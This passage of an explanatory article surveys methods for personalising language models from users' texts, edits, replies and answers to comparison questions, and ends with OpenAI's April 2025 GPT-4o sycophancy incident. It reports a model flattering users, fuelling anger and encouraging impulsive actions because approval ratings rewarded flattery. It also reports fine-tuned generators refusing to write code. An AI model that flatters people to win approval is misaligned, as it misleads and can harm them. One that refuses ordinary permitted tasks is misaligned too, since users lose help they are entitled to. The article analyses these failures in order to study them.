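| Fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no personal information | 27.3% |

Each figure comes from 128 comparisons, so its sampling error is about 4 points. DITTO led even though it used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is far weaker than GPT-4. The participants knew how to write prompts, but they got no better results by describing what they wanted than by supplying examples.

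One person labelled 500 pairs of responses from the original Mistral model. Training on all 500 choices left the generator far short of what DITTO had achieved with the person's four emails. Five hundred choices can carry up to 500 bits, but both responses in each pair were far from what the person would have written. Sampling the pairs from a generator already fine-tuned on the four emails helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 choices. With only one person tested, the exact ratio means little, but the result fits the point about responses missing from the pool.

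DITTO's narrow training often led the personalised generators to refuse to write programs. One response was "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues solved this by keeping the user-specific changes in a small set of added parameters and switching those parameters off for unrelated tasks.

#### How much text is enough?

Much larger collections of a person's writing can satisfy demanding readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by language models with excerpts by writers from graduate creative writing programmes, all imitating established authors. When the models had only instructions and a few examples in the prompt, general readers judged the AI and human excerpts about equally faithful to the author's style. In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning on an author's books led both expert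 and general readers to prefer the AI text. Preferences on style shifted towards the AI text by 53 percentage points among experts and 33 among general readers.

Mara hasn't written any novels, so a more relevant study for her is *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), which tested whether models could pick up an everyday author's style from a few samples in the prompt. It found that they still struggled. The studies also measure different things. Readers can judge whether a text sounds like an author, but only the author can judge whether it is what they wanted to write.

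A user's texts can also improve the prompt. In the PROSE method from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a language model infers a description of the user's preferences, writes a text that follows it, compares the result with the user's text and revises the description. It also checks the description against other samples. In a human test, outputs based on the description and example texts beat outputs based on the examples alone 69.4% of the time. A developer could instead train a selector on such texts, as Ma and colleagues did with their ranker.

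### Learning from edits to drafts

Edits take less effort than texts written from scratch, and people make them for their own purposes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which a system tries to infer the preference behind each edit. The paper's algorithm for this, CIPHER, changes only the generator's prompt, not the generator itself.

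For each new task, CIPHER finds the most similar past tasks, usually one or five, and combines the preferences it inferred from them into one description. The generator writes a draft with that description in its prompt. If the user changes very little, CIPHER stores the description as correct. Otherwise, it has a language model explain the edit and stores the explanation. Retrieving by task lets the system learn that Mara wants brief replies to friends but full sentences in letters to her landlord.

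The main test covered 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails compared with no learning. These reductions were about 37% and 78% of those that a system with the true preferences achieved. Learning a single description for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, because a preference inferred from one type of document was wrong for the others.

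Seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of a system that put past edits directly in the prompt, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. In another small test, people edited summaries to match a preference the researchers had assigned. Neither test showed whether CIPHER could learn a person's own taste.

#### Imitation or comparison?

CIPHER discards most of an edit when it turns the edit into a short description. Misra and colleagues instead trained the generator on the edits. In their theory, an editor turns any draft into the ideal response with probability at least γ. Under their assumptions, the distribution of edited texts is at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal distribution as the drafts were. Imitating the edited texts therefore removes most of the gap if γ is 0.9, but may leave up to 90% of it if γ is 0.1, because editors who fix one or two things leave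 most of each draft alone. Learning from comparisons between draft and edit requires only that the edit was an improvement.

They tested this with simulated editors who applied either all of a user's preferences or a new random subset each time. The table shows how much a thorough editor had to change the new drafts after training, measured as edit distance divided by the draft's length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
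|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learning from comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained generators | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation worked much better on summaries when the edits were thorough, as the theory predicts. Training on comparisons alone made one generator worse than before, possibly because such training tended to produce endless repetition, which the researchers had to trim. The last method tries all three generators and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the fewest edits. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures. In effect, it uses the amount of editing in place of a reward model's score, but to select a generator rather than a response.

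Misra and colleagues used 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. No individual supplies that many, so this kind of training suits a company or a large group of similar users better than it suits Mara.

#### What real editors do

Unlike real people, simulated editors don't get tired and have clearly defined preferences. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of methods that learn from edits, using both GPT-4o and real people as editors. With GPT-4o, the next draft was better after a single edit, but later edits added little. Among the 30 people in the final sample, putting past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. A method that kept a running list of preferences did improve, but only eight people used it. All eight seemed only to delete sentences,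 so the researchers hesitated to call the method better.

In one failure that would have affected Mara, the model correctly inferred that a participant had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the original or final length, and later summaries were no shorter. Storing "about 20 words" would be more useful than storing "shorter", which doesn't specify what the next draft should be shorter than.

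People also settle for text that differs from what they would write themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants wrote some personal texts alone, such as wedding vows or an apology, and edited AI drafts of others. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the results were still closer in style to AI text, and to other participants' edited drafts, than to the person's unassisted writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly found that people changed AI suggestions to keep their own voice or improve the phrasing, but often kept the underlying framing.

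An edited draft therefore understates how much a person's own writing differs from the generator's. It may still reflect what they want, because participants in Baumler and colleagues' study felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as those they had written alone. If Mara is happy with a light edit, it is enough for a system to learn to produce the edited version. But a system meant to write as she does should learn from texts she wrote without a generated draft.

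### Learning from follow-up messages

Most people who dislike an answer in a chat reply to it instead of editing it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in the WildChat logs. About 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. After the fifth turn of a conversation, that share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed satisfaction.

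Jin and colleagues used the logs in two ways. The first method has a language model rewrite each unsatisfactory response according to the user's reply, then trains the generator to prefer the rewrite. If Mara answers the detailed wine response with "too long, I'm at the sink", the rewrite is a short version and the original is the rejected response. The second method covers requests that got no feedback. It summarises the user's past conversations in a persona and samples 64 responses, which a reward model still scores, but with the persona added to its input. The generator then trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

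OpenAI's o3 model compared the trained generators' responses with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out conversations from 100 users. The original Llama generator won 32.5% of the time, the version trained with rewrites won 52.0%, and the version trained with persona-based rewards won 51.3%. Training with a shared reward, which used no persona, raised the win rate to 47.9%, so it achieved about four fifths of the gain from persona-based rewards. The gap was larger when o3 judged only which response better suited the user's persona, with the shared-reward version winning 52.7% of the time and the persona-based one 61.0%. Ten people preferred responses from both the rewrite-trained and persona-based versions to the original generator's more than 70% of the time, but they didn't compare them with responses from the shared-reward version.

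The first method also depends on a reward model, which removes low-quality examples and any rewrite that scores below the original. The gain was 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 without it. Real conversations contain careless prompts, contradictory requests and harmful feedback, so some filter is necessary. But a filter can discard what an unusual user asked for. For example, if the reward model favours detail, the short rewrite that Mara requested may score below the long original.

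#### Learning without a reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use replies without a reward model or a rewrite. Their method, SDPO, starts from the fact that a language model can usually correct itself once it has read a complaint. It gives the generator the user's reply in advance and recalculates how likely each word of its original response would have been. For the i-th word, the training signal is

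A_i = log [ P(word_i | prompt, reply, earlier words) / P(word_i | prompt, earlier words) ].

Suppose the generator wrote a word with probability 0.4, but given Mara's complaint about length, the probability would have been 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, so training makes the word less likely. Words that the complaint makes more likely get a positive signal. In the researchers' examples, replies unrelated to the response, such as a sudden arithmetic question, produced signals close to zero.

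Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback, raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate reached 50.7%, and the score on mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. These gains are small but required no human labels.

The tests of personalisation used simulated users, including one who wanted concise, casual responses suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained generator's responses beat the original's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the generator soon adapted. Another language model both played the user and judged the results, so real people might see a smaller benefit. A service would also need separate parameters for each user, since one user's complaints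 about length would otherwise shorten another's answers.

### Asking the right questions

A new user has no texts, edits or conversations to learn from, but the system can ask a few questions, and it learns more if it chooses them well. Suppose 16 candidates differ only in length, and Mara likes each one less the further it is from her ideal length. Asking her to compare the eighth shortest with the ninth shows which half contains her favourite, so four consistent answers are enough to find it. If her tastes followed no pattern, this would take 15 comparisons. If someone picks the better response only 73% of the time, as Tomas does with the wine pair, each answer gives at most 0.16 bits of information, and identifying one of 16 candidates takes about 25 questions.

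UserAlign, from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), applies this idea to the candidate pool. Like PReF, it fits a small personal reward model to the user's choices, but it aims to find a good response rather than learn the user's weights precisely. It borrows methods for bandit problems, in which a learner must find the best of several options through repeated trials. Each choice narrows down the weights and so also provides information about candidates the user hasn't seen.

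*T-POP* (2025) also trains a personal reward model from the user's choices, but uses it to guide responses as they are written rather than to select from a finished pool. An unchanged generator writes two responses, with the reward model influencing each next word. The system chooses words partly to suit its current estimate of the user's taste and partly to make the comparison informative. The user picks one response, and the reward model updates before the next pair is written. T-POP can therefore produce responses that ordinary sampling rarely would. However, it relies on reward-guided decoding, which barely improved the text in Rezk and colleagues' tests, where retrieved examples did better with the larger generators.

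*Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), a more recent method, changes the prompt. It prepares a fixed set of possible personas from a user's history, then has the generator answer once with the persona the user currently seems to prefer and once with another chosen to be informative. The user's choices between these answers determine which persona stays in the prompt. More comparisons won't help if none of the prepared personas fits the user.

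All three methods rely on comparisons, so each answer gives at most one bit of information. Answering also takes the user's time. Mara might answer four questions when she sets up an account, but not while the stain is drying.

### Silence, corrections and privacy

Few people edit drafts or reply with feedback, and those who do may not be typical. CIPHER counts an unedited draft as a success, but Mara may have left it unedited because she copied one sentence and closed the window. A developer who learns only from complaints will learn mostly about the preferences of people who complain. One answer is that methods such as DITTO need only a few examples per person. Another is that Jin and colleagues' second method can learn from requests without feedback, although it still needs enough past conversations to write a persona.

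Edits and replies also mix taste with correction. If Mara changes "hot water" to "cold water" in a draft, she is correcting an error that would harm Tomas's shirt too. If she deletes the paragraph on bleach, she may dislike detail or know that her friend has no bleach. A developer who treats the correction as Mara's personal taste loses a chance to improve Tomas's answers, and applying her deletion to everyone would make his answers worse. To tell the two apart, the developer could check whether many users make the same change, which suggests a correction, or ask for a reason. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each step gave a comparison between two nearly identical texts, which makes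 it much clearer what the annotator objected to. Training on these comparisons worked better than training on ordinary choices between two responses.

Privacy is harder to fix because the most informative texts are often the most private. An email in Mara's own style may name her doctor or her employer. *PersonaEdit* (2026), a study of editing a model's parameters to store each user's preferences, warns of privacy leaks and manipulation, and notes that edits are hard to undo. A written description is safer in one respect, since CIPHER's users can read and change what the system has inferred. Asking questions avoids the need for a history. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that learning from conversations requires transparency and consent. Both matter more when users don't expect a complaint about a long answer to become training data.

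### When approval rewards flattery

People sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them, and in April 2025 this became a problem for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that the company finished releasing on 25 April made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

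OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes, which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

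Giving an approval signal more weight can lead training to favour flattery even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while the approval signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest response leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At 40%, the flattering response leads by 0.2, and training pushes the generator towards it.

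OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user tests were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped cause the problem.

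The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

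Some personal signals carry this risk more than others. Mara's ratings and replies reflect her opinion of how the assistant treated her, while an email she wrote to a friend only shows how she writes. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from pressure to give a misleading answer. OpenAI also responded to the episode by promising users more control over ChatGPT's personality, saying that a single default can't suit everyone. That would help Mara get shorter answers, but a reward fitted only to her approval could lead to more effective flattery than a shared one, because it could reflect what she in particular likes to hear.
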